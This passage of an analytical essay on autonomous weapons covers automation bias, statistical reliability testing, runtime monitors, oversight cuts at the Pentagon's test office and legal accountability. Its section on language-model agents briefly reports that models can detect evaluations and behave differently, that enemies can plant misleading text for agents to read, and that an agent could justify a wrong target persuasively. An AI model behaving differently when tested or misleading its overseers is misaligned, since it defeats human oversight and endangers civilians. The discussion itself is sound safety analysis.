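A second mistake followed when the aircraft was within about 15 nautical miles. A crew member began reporting that it was descending towards the ship, although his own screen would have shown it climbing. Navy medical specialists thought that stress may have led him to fit the data to the attack he expected. The captain's main adviser on air defence could have checked the height on his own console, but he passed the report on, later explaining that he had no reason to doubt people he knew to be reliable. The large displays the captain was watching could not show height. The captain was also fighting Iranian gunboats and had less than a minute for the final decision.

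Although the US military was investigating itself, its investigators preferred the ship's tapes to the crew's testimony on these points. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought the false report of a descent may have been pivotal, while Crowe doubted that it was decisive.

The crew relied too much on a false military code, too little on the reading that showed the aircraft climbing, and a great deal on each other. The accident is therefore poor evidence that sailors reject good advice from machines, or that a fully autonomous ship would have held its fire. Software would not have mistaken the climb for a descent, but it too would have had to deal with the false code if it had received the reading from the wrongly aimed instrument.

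### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Over-reliance is much clearer in two accidents during the invasion of Iraq. On 23 March 2003, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the Kuwaiti border, killing both crew members. A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The aircraft's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, was probably not working. The operators had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The board thought that if the operators had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

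On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, later found that the Patriot had operated largely automatically and that its crews had learned to trust its software. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

The operators could in principle have stopped the attack on the Tornado, but they had little independent information to check the software against. Telling them to be more sceptical would have helped only if they could have consulted another source, such as the aircraft's flight plan or a report from another radar. Scepticism is also risky, because an operator who waits too long may let a real missile through.

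### Lavender and nominal oversight

An army can keep a human in the process without getting much human judgment. Wood and Rebera list several reasons, including that people may not understand the system well enough, follow every step it takes, or be quick enough to intervene. The best-known dispute about this concerns Lavender, software that flagged suspected members of armed groups in Gaza for the Israeli army.

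The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported on Lavender in +972 Magazine in April 2024. Intelligence officers told him that they often spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving an attack, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. They also said that the army knew the software was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. An officer working at that speed could approve 180 names in an hour, of which about 18 would be errors. If most of those errors were men whom the software had mistaken for fighters, confirming that the target was a man would catch few of them.

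The army denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Later reporting has also disputed Abraham's account. Citing a Washington Post article from December 2024, Kahn and colleagues think the first reports were probably wrong about operators having only seconds to decide. They think the army's use of Lavender reflected how much confidence its commanders required before a strike.

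If officers approved names without thinking, more time and better training might have helped. If commanders chose to accept low confidence, officers could have followed every rule and still approved attacks on the wrong people. Kahn and colleagues recognise this danger in general terms. Senior officers may write procedures that tell staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, and the fault then lies with those officers. Outsiders cannot tell which account of Lavender is right without the army's records of how long each review took and how often reviewers rejected a name.

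### Training, displays and explanations

People tend to supervise machines less well as the machines become more reliable. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Suppose that software is wrong in 5 per cent of cases and an alert operator catches four out of five errors, so that one case in 100 still goes wrong. If engineers then reduce the software's error rate to 1 per cent, but the operator relaxes and catches only one error in five, 0.8 cases in 100 go wrong. An 80 per cent cut in software errors has reduced uncaught errors by only 20 per cent.

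Training can counter this if trainees regularly see the machine fail. After the Vincennes accident, the US Department of Defense's inquiry suggested that some drones in live missile exercises should fly like airliners, close to simulated hostile targets. An army could do the same on land by putting tractors and ambulances among the targets in a drone exercise. Experience alone is less useful. Lee and See describe research in which pilots, who were used to automation, trusted and relied on it more than students did. That familiarity could just as easily lead to over-reliance.

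Better displays are a simpler remedy when the machine already has the information people need. The inquiry recommended an option to show an aircraft's altitude on the Vincennes's large screens, and a way to make the transponder instrument follow the aircraft the operator had selected. Either change would have removed an opportunity for error without requiring anyone to be calmer or more sceptical.

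Displaying a system's uncertainty helps operators only if the figure is accurate. "Tank, 72 per cent" tells an operator more than "tank" only if the software is right in 72 per cent of such cases. Engineers can check this on a test range, but the figure may be wrong once the enemy changes its camouflage. Its apparent precision could then lead operators to trust the system more than they would if they saw only a plain label.

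Explaining a system's output does not always help people trust it to the right degree. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the best designs make people engage critically with an output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple, or that take a lot of effort to follow, can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Wood adds that an explanation is useful only to someone who has reason to trust it, and that a false explanation may do more harm than none. An operator under fire may find a second camera angle more useful than a written explanation of why the software chose a target.

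### Soldiers as handlers

Wood proposes treating the people who use opaque AI systems as handlers, like soldiers who work with combat dogs. A handler cannot see into a dog's mind but knows from long experience when the dog is likely to misbehave. Wood argues that such familiarity matters more than transparency, and that armies should organise themselves to produce it.

Handlers would start working with a system while engineers were still training it. They would learn what data it was trained on, watch it make mistakes and try to trick or break it. In the field, they would have to refuse to release the system if they judged that an attack would endanger too many civilians. Afterwards, they would help technicians work out what went wrong and have a say in any retraining. In most armies, by contrast, soldiers receive a finished product and a course on how to operate it.

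Wood acknowledges that the comparison with dogs fails in some respects. A dog's mistake is usually tied to one situation, while a software mistake may reveal a fault in every weapon that runs the same program. An enemy can also corrupt the data a system learns from. Soldiers may become too attached to their machines, as bomb-disposal teams have done. One soldier ran 50 metres under machine-gun fire to recover a robot. Wood suggests pairing handlers with the software and loading it into a vehicle just before a mission, so that handlers would keep their partner even if the vehicle were lost.

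Unlike a dog, a drone may start to behave very differently overnight after a software update, and the handler's instincts would then be out of date. Rare errors are also hard to learn from experience. If a system makes a serious mistake once in 200 runs, a handler who watches 200 runs has a 37 per cent chance of seeing none (0.995²⁰⁰). Wood offers no experiment showing that handlers' gut feelings predict failures, and acknowledges that only research on real teams can show whether explanations improve or weaken those instincts.

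The proposal is most plausible for a small number of expensive systems, such as an uncrewed aircraft that flies with the same squadron for years. It would be hard to apply to cheap munitions that an army launches by the hundred and never sees again. Some of Wood's ideas would be useful even for those munitions. For example, an army could have a few experienced soldiers try to break each new version of the software before anyone else used it.

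### Trust as a means of adoption

Defence ministries have their own reasons for wanting soldiers to trust autonomous systems. *Trusting technology to wage war* (2024), an analysis of American, British and Australian military documents, argues that official talk of trust helps get these systems adopted and diverts attention from political questions about whom armies will use them against and why. For example, in 2016 the US Defense Science Board called trust "core to DoD's success in broader adoption of autonomy", and Britain's 2022 defence AI strategy described trust as an enabler of any large-scale use of AI.

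*Trusted autonomous systems in defence* (Krause, 2021), a policy review for a British research programme, describes trust among the armed forces as "underdeveloped" and recommends long-term engagement to close the gaps. But low trust is a problem only if the systems deserve more. If a drone often mistakes tractors for armoured vehicles, soldiers are right to distrust it, and persuading them otherwise would make them worse at their jobs. The review also says that there is little research on the subject.

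The criticism applies to some parts of these documents more than others. American policy also refers to "appropriate levels of trust", and the British government wants "justified trust" based on evidence of how systems perform. Krause quotes an American naval commander's warning against trusting machines too much. A ministry could show that it meant this by publishing cases in which it delayed or cancelled a system because soldiers distrusted it.

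### When no operator is present

Most of this evidence is about people who receive a machine's output and can overrule it, but no one has that role during an attack by a fully autonomous munition.

The commander who releases a fully autonomous weapon decides whether to rely on it, and that decision has to be right for the whole mission. Unlike an operator watching a video feed, the commander cannot stop relying on the software after launch if fog comes in or a school bus appears. Limits on the weapon's operating area and time help because they leave less opportunity for conditions to change after launch.

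The commander also has less information, because munitions that destroy themselves provide little feedback and so cannot easily be learned from through experience. Commanders have to rely on a test report, the manufacturer's description of the software and a staff officer's account of what is in the area. The captain of the Vincennes similarly trusted an adviser who trusted a crew member, and none of them checked the aircraft's altitude.

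Automation bias can still occur at this stage. A planner may accept software's estimate that a district is empty, or assume that a weapon that worked in one province will work in the next. People can also rely on these systems too little. After one munition hits a friendly truck, a commander may ground 500 others and send infantry instead, even if the munitions would have caused fewer deaths overall.

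In the closest experimental evidence on such decisions, the West Point cadets gave an adviser's advice more weight when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested. They could not check this claim, and it did not predict how good the advice was. Commanders releasing fully autonomous weapons would often have to act on the same kind of assurance, so their trust can be warranted only if the tests are good.

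### A study that could settle the question

A better experiment would vary how well the system performs. Researchers could ask serving officers to decide whether to release a simulated munition into each of several areas, after reading a short file on the munition's tests, its software version and the civilians nearby. The true error rate might range from one in 50 to one in 5,000. Some files would describe tests of an older software version or in a different landscape. If officers rely on the system to the right degree, they should release the munition more readily when it performs well and notice when the tests do not apply.

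The same researchers could test whether training causes better judgment by randomly assigning officers to ordinary training, Wood's handler training or no training. Kahn and colleagues also want to study sergeants, older officers and other services, and propose experiments with whole teams to see what happens when trusting the software is part of the procedure. A full study would include errors of omission and put participants under time pressure.

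The main obstacle to measuring over-reliance among operators who supervise a system is the number of trials required. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in over-reliance from 8 to 4 per cent, researchers need about 550 independent trials with wrong advice in each group. If the software errs once in 100 cases, that means 55,000 trials per group, or 275 soldiers completing 200 each. At one error in 1,000 cases, they would need ten times as many. Making the software err more often would shorten the experiment, but people watch an unreliable machine more closely, so the results would overstate how well they supervise a reliable one.

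## Whether testing can show that a system deserves trust

A commander who launches a fully autonomous munition usually has to judge its reliability from a test report. The report's value depends on how many trials it covers, which is easy to calculate, and on how closely they resemble the fighting ahead, which is much harder to establish.

### How much a run of successful trials proves

Suppose testers fly an unarmed munition over civilian vehicles and record whether its software mistakes any of them for a military target. If the software errs with probability p on each vehicle, the chance of no errors over n vehicles is (1 − p)ⁿ. NASA researchers Butler and Finelli used the same model in their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*.

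A clean run is persuasive only if bad software would probably have failed it. To rule out an error rate of p or worse with confidence C, testers need enough trials for (1 − p)ⁿ to fall to 1 − C. Solving for n gives:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

In a test designed for 95 per cent confidence, software with exactly the error rate that testers want to rule out has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing.

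| Error rate to rule out | Trials needed with no errors | Trials needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | about 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 |

A single error therefore raises the number of trials required by more than half. Testers also have to decide beforehand how many errors they will allow. If they keep adding trials after each error until the total looks acceptable, bad software gets several chances to pass.

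Good software can also fail a test. A system that errs once in 10,000 cases has about a 26 per cent chance of failing a test that allows no errors in 2,995 trials. If testers plan 4,740 trials and allow one error, that chance drops to about 8 per cent.

Small tests prove very little about a system's reliability. Even three hits out of three in Ukraine's September 2026 test of drone guidance modules would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the drone hits its target at least 37 per cent of the time.

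Some reliability claims are too strong to test. Butler and Finelli considered flight software that must fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour missions. Testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, for the first failure, and with 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years. But nobody expects a munition to be that reliable, and a drone can pass dozens of vehicles in one test flight. An army that wanted to rule out an error rate of 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000, could afford the trials.

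### When the war differs from the test range

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and that testers draw them from the conditions of real use. The trials are not independent if, for example, a drone passes 100 vehicles a day for 30 days, because vehicles on the same day share the same light, dust and roads. If the correlation between results on the same day is only 0.1, the usual correction for clustered samples reduces 3,000 trials to the equivalent of about 275 independent ones. A clean run would then rule out error rates above roughly 1 in 90, rather than 1 in 1,000.

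Choosing trials that represent real use is even harder. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists factors that could affect an autonomous system, including sun angle, snow, vegetation, bystanders, wildlife and enemy actions. It estimates that the possible combinations could easily number in the billions to trillions. Testers can try a sample instead of every combination, but to make the sample representative they need to know the conditions of use, and nobody knows which mixture of weather, terrain and traffic the next war will involve.

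One response is to make a separate claim for each environment. Four kinds of terrain, three kinds of weather, and day and night make 24 environments. To rule out an error rate of 1 in 1,000 in each, testers need 24 × 2,995 trials, or almost 72,000. For 95 per cent confidence that all 24 claims are true together, they need about 148,000.

An army might instead spread 2,995 trials evenly across the 24 environments and report a single result. Each environment would get about 125 trials, enough to rule out only error rates above about 1 in 42. The average could look excellent even if the software often made mistakes in one environment, such as villages on snowy nights, and a commander fighting there would have little relevant evidence.

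Software updates create another difficulty because, strictly, each new version starts again at zero trials. If a test range can run 500 trials a month and the manufacturer updates the recognition software monthly, no version will reach 2,995. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for testing AI-enabled systems, notes that even retraining on the same data can produce a different model. It also tells testers to consider what happens when engineers compress a model to fit different hardware. This matters for cheap drones, whose small computers may not run the version that did well in the laboratory.

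The best-known American trials of autonomous fighter aircraft showed that the technology could work, which was their purpose, but provided little evidence about how often it would fail. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, reported in 2024 that AI software had flown a modified F-16, the X-62A, in dogfights against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots on board did not have to take over during the dogfights. Across 21 test flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Even 21 safe flights by one unchanged system would rule out only failure rates above about 13 per cent, and these flights tested a series of different systems.

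AI coding tools will probably make updates more frequent. According to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026), a Pentagon instruction that took effect in September 2026 treats AI-generated code as "unverified input" and requires a human to approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. Teams must also record which models and versions they used. These rules help investigators trace a fault, but a reviewer cannot tell from a recognition system's code how often the system will mistake a tractor for a tank.

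### An enemy who looks for mistakes

An enemy, unlike the weather, will try to fool a weapon, so random trials can understate how often it will fail in battle. Suppose one view in 10,000 makes the software mistake a tank for a harmless object. Random trials will rarely include that view. If the enemy discovers it and can reproduce it, the enemy can present every tank that way, and the error rate could approach 100 per cent, even though the original test result may have been accurate for an enemy who did not react.

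In his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, the former Pentagon official Paul Scharre describes a DARPA exercise in which engineers spent six days training a system to detect US Marines as they walked around it. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach the system undetected, using improvised disguises and unusual movements, and all eight succeeded. The exercise predates today's recognition models, which might well detect the same tricks. But the Marines needed no knowledge of the software and had very little time to prepare, whereas an enemy army may have months and a captured drone to study.

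The Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons calls for tests against "adaptive adversaries". The 2024 manual more specifically requires live-fire tests to cover attempts to deceive a model, corrupt its data or extract information from it. The value of such tests depends on the skill of the people playing the enemy. A successful attack reveals a real weakness, but if the team fails after two weeks, the army learns only that this team could not succeed in that time.

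Software that accepts looser matches may also attack more civilian vehicles, so testers need to repeat the trials with civilian vehicles after every countermeasure, even if the software update was only meant to improve the hit rate.

### Simulation

Simulation makes more trials possible. According to the Department of Defense's guidebook, fast computers can test an autonomous system in trillions of simulated scenarios. Simulations can also cover situations too dangerous or rare to stage, such as a child running in front of a target in the last second of an attack.

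A trillion simulated trials can give a precise error rate for the simulated world. If the simulator leaves out mud on the camera or the way old paint reflects infrared light, the rate in the field may be different. Engineers can check the simulator by using it to predict the results of live trials and then running those trials. But 300 error-free live trials support only an error rate below 1 in 100, even if the simulator predicts 1 in 10,000. To confirm the lower rate directly, testers would need 29,956 error-free live trials, which the simulation was meant to replace.

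Simulation is more useful for finding faults than for proving that few remain. If a simulation shows that errors increase when the sun is low, for example, testers can concentrate their live flights at dawn and dusk. If the live flights show the same increase, testers have more reason to trust the simulator's results for similar conditions, though not for conditions it leaves out.

The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) warned that technical measures of performance may not correspond directly to operational performance. For example, a drone whose recognition model labels 99 per cent of video frames correctly could still attack the wrong vehicle if the errors come in the final seconds, when the drone commits to its dive.

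### Staged release and monitors

An army can also collect evidence in the field before it relies on a system. The software could first run on a drone that a pilot controls, recording what it would have attacked without being able to attack anything. A unit that flew 50 such missions a day, each passing six civilian vehicles, would accumulate 2,995 trials in ten days under the real conditions of that front. The software could then attack under supervision, and only after that without it.

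This is probably the best source of realistic evidence, but someone must establish what each vehicle really was, and an analyst looking at the same blurred video may make the same mistake as the software. The trials are also clustered, and the enemy may not develop countermeasures until the weapon is widely used. Once the munitions attack for real, they destroy their own cameras, so evidence becomes scarcer as the risk rises.

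Extrapolating from improvement during these stages is no substitute for testing the next version. Butler and Finelli examined one experimental program whose failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs after the first repair to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. They calculated that reaching the reliability of their flight-software example would take 23 repairs, and that finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years. A munition needs far fewer repairs to reach a failure rate of, say, 1 in 1,000, but each new version still has to be tested.

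A monitor, or "runtime assurance", is a separate and usually simpler program that stops a system or switches it to a safer mode when it leaves the conditions it was tested in. It works best when engineers can measure the limit directly. For example, a monitor can abort an attack when time runs out, when the drone descends too low or when it loses track of its position. Monitors are less reliable at detecting unfamiliar objects. If the software cannot distinguish a harvester from a self-propelled gun, the monitor detects nothing unfamiliar and the attack continues.

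Monitors need testing too. Suppose the recognition software errs once in 1,000 cases and the manufacturer promises a monitor that catches at least 90 per cent of the errors, which would reduce the rate to 1 in 10,000. To support the promise at 95 per cent confidence, testers must see the monitor catch 29 errors out of 29. The software makes 29 errors in about 29,000 trials, so testing the monitor takes almost as many trials as testing the whole system directly for the lower rate. Testers could provoke errors to save time, but the monitor might catch those more easily than the ones that occur naturally.

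Under the 2024 manual, testers should support such monitors, ways to return to an earlier software version, and ways to detect when incoming data has drifted from the test data. These safeguards could prevent a fault from recurring on a fleet of reusable aircraft, but they help much less when an army launches hundreds of munitions at once.

### Proofs and safety arguments

Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets a written specification for every possible input, not only the ones testers tried. It suits small, critical parts of a weapon. Engineers could prove, for instance, that the software never arms the warhead after the time limit or when the weapon's calculated position is outside the permitted area.

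The proof covers only the calculated position, so it does not protect against a jammer that makes the drone miscalculate where it is. Engineers also cannot prove that the recognition program will always distinguish tanks from tractors, because nobody can specify exactly what a tank looks like in every possible image. But if they keep this program separate from the arming program, the manufacturer can update it without invalidating the proof about the arming program.

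No single method is enough, and the guidebook recommends combining them in an assurance case. This is a structured argument that starts with a claim, such as "this munition is acceptably safe over open farmland in daylight", and divides it into smaller claims, for example about the error rate, the time limit and the operators' training. Each smaller claim must rest on evidence that a reader can inspect, such as trial results or a proof.

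The method helps because it exposes gaps in the evidence. In the presentation *A brief update on inevitable doubt*, software reliability specialist Strigini (2025) recalls that his colleague Bev Littlewood asked in the 1980s how Airbus had turned a required failure rate of one in a billion flights into a claimed fact. Strigini argues that writing out the probabilities can show that a claim is outlandish, but that a more modest version may be provable once someone gathers the missing evidence. For a munition, "safe in all weather" might become "fewer than one error in 1,000 vehicles, in daylight, on this software version".

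Organising an argument well does not add evidence to it, and a manufacturer can produce hundreds of pages that leave out a condition in which its weapon fails. An independent reviewer therefore has to read the argument and look for what is missing.

### The Pentagon's test office

In the United States, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is responsible for much of this work. Congress created the office in 1983 after weapons such as the M16 rifle had failed in combat. The office issued the 2024 manual, and one of the manual's main safeguards is a set of test data that developers never see, so they cannot tune their software to it. The directive also requires the office to judge whether the autonomous weapons it oversees have met testing standards.

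In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff and drop functions that the law did not require. The civilian posts listed by department in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026. Senator Warren's office (2026), in a letter that also cites GAO, puts the number before the cuts at 126. The land warfare department went from 19 posts to five by January.

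The office also reduced the number of weapon programmes it oversees from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, so the workload per person rose less than it would have from the staff cuts alone. The four departments that cover air, naval, land and space warfare had about four programmes per civilian post before the cuts, ten just after them and six in January 2026. The remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes than before, programmes in fields they did not know well, or both. They also lost access to test data for about two months when a support contract stopped.

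The Pentagon expected the reorganisation to save more than $300 million a year, and GAO found that it had streamlined some processes. GAO also found a greater risk of undocumented faults, but did not identify a particular weapon that had reached troops with one. The armed services must test autonomous weapons whether or not the office oversees them, but the cuts weakened the independent check on those tests.

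That check is especially limited for programmes on the Pentagon's fast track for prototypes and rapid fielding. In February 2026 the office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 such efforts, according to Senator Warren's letter. Some of the staff feared that the services could use this route to avoid certain tests. Drone technology changes quickly, which makes fast-track buying suitable but is also a reason to test drones more often.

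Outsiders have lost access as well. On 30 July 2026 the office removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports, which the Pentagon said would strengthen operational security. The watchdog group POGO found the files still on the website in mid-August and published copies. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a list of the conditions in which a weapon fails would help an enemy. But an army could publish the number of trials, the broad conditions and whether the software has changed since, without revealing how to defeat the weapon.

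In December 2025, GAO recommended 13 changes to the Pentagon's testing policies, such as involving testers earlier and testing more often. The Pentagon said it agreed fully with seven, agreed partly with five and disagreed with one. By August 2026 it had addressed none of the 13, according to Senator Warren's office.

### Language-model agents

The guidance has a large gap in its coverage of the newest software. The Department of Defense's 2024 manual does not apply to generative AI, which includes language models, or to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. The department promises to update the manual when suitable test procedures "mature". The 2025 guidebook does not cover decision aids that do not physically act. Neither document therefore covers a language-model agent that plans strikes for an officer to approve.

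An agent that reads orders and reports, writes plans, uses other software and responds to the results is harder to test than image-recognition software. A recognition model returns one of a fixed set of labels, so testers can list every kind of mistake it can make. An agent with 20 possible actions at each of 30 steps could follow about 10³⁹ different sequences, and a real agent that writes free text could follow many more.

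Testers could still apply the formula without listing these sequences. If an agent completed 2,995 missions without a serious error, and the missions were a fair sample of real ones, testers could rule out an error rate of 1 in 1,000 however complicated the agent was. Experts would have to judge each mission. At two hours each, this would take about 6,000 hours, which is expensive but possible for a major weapon programme.

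A fair sample of test cases is hard to obtain because officers can phrase an order in countless ways and the enemy can plant misleading text where an agent will read it. Some models can also distinguish a test from real use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models did this better than chance, though not as well as people. If a model detects a test and behaves differently as a result, that trial does not show how it will behave in use.

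Engineers can limit the damage by letting the agent act only through a small, conventional program they have verified. The program might reject any target outside a set area or any strike without an officer's approval. This would rule out some errors, but the agent could still choose the wrong truck inside the area and give the officer a persuasive reason for it. Anthropic, a leading developer of language models, has objected that such models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The evidence is more likely to support using them for tasks where people can easily spot an error before it does harm, such as scheduling reconnaissance flights.

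### What evidence would justify release

A government should base the threshold for releasing a system on the number of wrongful attacks it is prepared to risk, because the same error rate can be tolerable in one operation and disastrous in another. Suppose it plans 1,000 launches of a munition that will pass six civilian vehicles per launch, and will accept at most one expected wrongful attack. The munition will inspect 6,000 civilian vehicles in total, so its error rate must be no higher than 1 in 6,000. Testers need about 18,000 independent trials without an error to support that at 95 per cent confidence.

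If the same munition searched a larger area and passed 360 civilian vehicles per launch, testers would need more than a million error-free trials. Limits on area and time therefore reduce both the evidence an army needs and the number of people at risk.

The decision to release a system should depend on more than the number of trials. The trials should use the exact software and hardware that the army will launch, in the terrain, season and light in which it will fight, with test data the developer has never seen. A separate team should have tried seriously to deceive the system and published at least whether it succeeded. Engineers should have verified the limits on where and how long the system can operate, and tested what happens when the drone loses track of its position. An independent office should have seen all the results, including those from abandoned trials. The approval should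 expire when the software or the enemy's tactics change substantially. A munition that attacks warships at sea might meet these conditions now, because few civilian ships look like warships and the background varies less than on land. Probably no one has published such evidence for a munition that attacks vehicles near a town.

Several researchers doubt that testing can support a general threshold. Cools and Maathuis concluded from their review that nobody can fully guarantee the reliability of autonomous weapons, because their components interact unpredictably and they meet unexpected situations. This also applies to aircraft and missiles that armies already use, so it counts against a promise of perfection more than against a stated error rate. Littlewood argued more moderately in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that scientific evidence can justify only relatively modest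 claims about software. Claiming an error rate of 1 in 6,000 under narrow conditions is modest by aviation standards.

Wood objects to measuring trustworthiness on a single scale, because a high score for hitting vehicles could hide a disregard for nearby civilians. Separate thresholds for hitting targets and sparing civilians would answer only part of this objection, because testers cannot mark a judgment about proportionality right or wrong when informed officers would disagree about it.

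The American directive makes a senior official responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but it contains no figures. Statisticians can tell that official how many trials a threshold requires, but not how many wrongly attacked farmers are acceptable. A weapon will have an error rate in service even if nobody has agreed on an acceptable one.

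## Who can be held to account for an unlawful attack

Even a well-tested weapon will sometimes attack the wrong target, and the survivors will want to know who is responsible. An invented case helps to compare the legal routes. An army launches the loitering munition from the earlier farmland example to spend two hours searching 90 square kilometres for military vehicles. After 70 minutes it misidentifies a civilian bus as a troop carrier and kills 20 passengers. A sergeant launched it, a captain approved the launch, and a colonel had ordered searches of this kind along the whole front. The manufacturer's trials found an error rate of one in 1,000 civilian vehicles, so, as in the earlier example, each search has about a 30 per cent chance of ending in an attack on a civilian vehicle.

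An attacker who makes an honest and reasonable mistake about a target has generally not broken the law of war, so the strike is not unlawful simply because the passengers were civilians. It is unlawful if its planners neglected feasible precautions. Accepting a 30 per cent risk over a farming district very probably counts as neglect, especially if a smaller area would have served. But an attack can be unlawful without anyone having committed a crime.

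### War crimes

The captain is the obvious person to prosecute. The Rome Statute, the treaty that founded the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. Article 30 requires intent and knowledge. Where a crime depends on a consequence, the accused must have meant to cause it or known that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The court's judges interpreted these words as requiring virtual certainty in the Bemba case (2009) and again in the Lubanga appeal (2014).

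The captain meant to destroy military vehicles, and a 30 per cent risk is far from a certainty. Article 32 also excuses a mistake of fact if the mistake means the accused lacked the required intent. A charge against the captain would therefore almost certainly fail.

The colonel is more exposed to prosecution. Someone who orders 100 such searches should expect about 30 attacks on civilian vehicles, and the chance of none is practically zero. A prosecutor could argue that the colonel was virtually certain civilians would die, even without knowing which ones. The defence would reply that the searches were aimed at military vehicles and that the civilian deaths were incidental. The prosecutor would then have to charge a different crime, launching an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. Nobody knows whether a court would add up the risk over many launches.

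Other courts have accepted less than certainty. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose troops had shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions forbids attacking civilians "wilfully", and the judges held that this includes recklessness, which means knowingly taking a serious risk without justification. They held that it does not include negligence, where a person should have known of the risk but did not.

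By that standard the captain could be guilty if he or she had read the trial report, known how busy the roads were and still approved the launch. The proof would fail if nobody had multiplied the error rate by the amount of traffic, because the captain could then truthfully say that one error in 1,000 sounded safe.

The ICC need not follow the Galić ruling. Lawyers who favour the wider standard point out that Article 30 applies "unless otherwise provided". However, the Rome Statute's list of war crimes uses the word "intentionally" for attacks on civilians, so the narrower reading seems more natural. The court also has limited reach. The United States and Russia have not joined, although it can try their soldiers for crimes committed in a member state such as Ukraine.

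A mistaken identification has led to murder convictions at least once. In 2022 a Dutch court sentenced three men in their absence to life in prison for their part in shooting down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine. It held that they would be guilty even if they had taken the airliner for a military aircraft. But the court also found that they lacked combatant immunity, which protects soldiers from prosecution for acts of war that are not war crimes. A captain in a state's armed forces would normally have that protection.

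### Command responsibility

Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes a military commander criminally responsible for crimes committed by forces under his or her effective command and control if the commander knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is an easier standard to meet than Article 30's, so Article 28 looks like a promising way to hold the colonel responsible.

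Command responsibility presupposes that a subordinate committed a crime. An autonomous weapon cannot commit one, because it has no intent or knowledge, and the ICC tries only human beings. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* describes autonomous weapons as subordinates in a military hierarchy and argues that they obscure command responsibility without eliminating it, since people still decide how to use them. That is a fair description of how armies work, but it does not identify a crime committed by a subordinate.

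Even if a treaty required courts to treat the munition as a soldier, the colonel would still escape conviction in the bus case, because a human soldier who honestly mistook a bus for a troop carrier would not have committed a war crime either. The rule could make the colonel liable only if the machine had done something that would be criminal for a person, such as attacking soldiers it had identified as surrendering.

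The colonel could still be held responsible under Article 28 for a human subordinate's crime. If the captain had launched the munition over a market to kill the people there, and the colonel should have known of the plan, both could be guilty. In the bus case, the prosecution has no such crime to rely on. After the first report of a destroyed bus, every further launch under the same orders would make it easier to prove that the colonel knew of the danger, but the charge would then concern the colonel's own orders and not a subordinate's crime.

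### The state that launched it

The law of state responsibility fits the bus case best, because it does not require a guilty individual. Under Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for everything its armed forces do in a war. The launch was plainly such an act, so the state would be responsible even if the machine chose the target.

Landmines, a much simpler kind of machine, provide a precedent. After the 1998 to 2000 war between Eritrea and Ethiopia, a claims commission awarded Ethiopia $1.5 million for deaths and injuries from landmines. As Oxford Political Review points out, the commission held Eritrea responsible for its decision to lay the mines and for what it failed to do afterwards, even though the mines operated without human oversight.

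The families would have to prove that the army broke a rule, most plausibly the duty to take feasible precautions. The army holds the evidence they need, which includes the launch order, the trial report and any records of what the planners knew about traffic. If it refuses to release these, the families' only evidence is the burnt-out bus and some fragments of the munition.

Even with good evidence, victims' families may find no court that will hear their claim. In 2012 the International Court of Justice ruled that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by letting victims of Nazi crimes sue Germany in Italian courts. Suing in US courts is no easier for victims of American forces, because the law that allows people to sue the US government excludes claims arising from combat. The families' own government can claim on their behalf, but only if it chooses to and a court or commission has jurisdiction.

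Such claims sometimes succeed. Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice over the airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down in 1988, and in 1996 Washington agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting liability. The Eritrea–Ethiopia commission existed because both governments agreed to it in their peace settlement, and it did not make its final awards until 2009. In July 2025, the European Court of Human Rights found Russia responsible for the downing of MH17, but by then Russia had left the Council of Europe and did not recognise the ruling.

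### Suing the manufacturer

If an American company built the munition, the families might sue it in the United States. The main obstacle is the government-contractor defence, which the Supreme Court set out in *Boyle v. United Technologies* in 1988. Under this defence, a manufacturer is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the manufacturer warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

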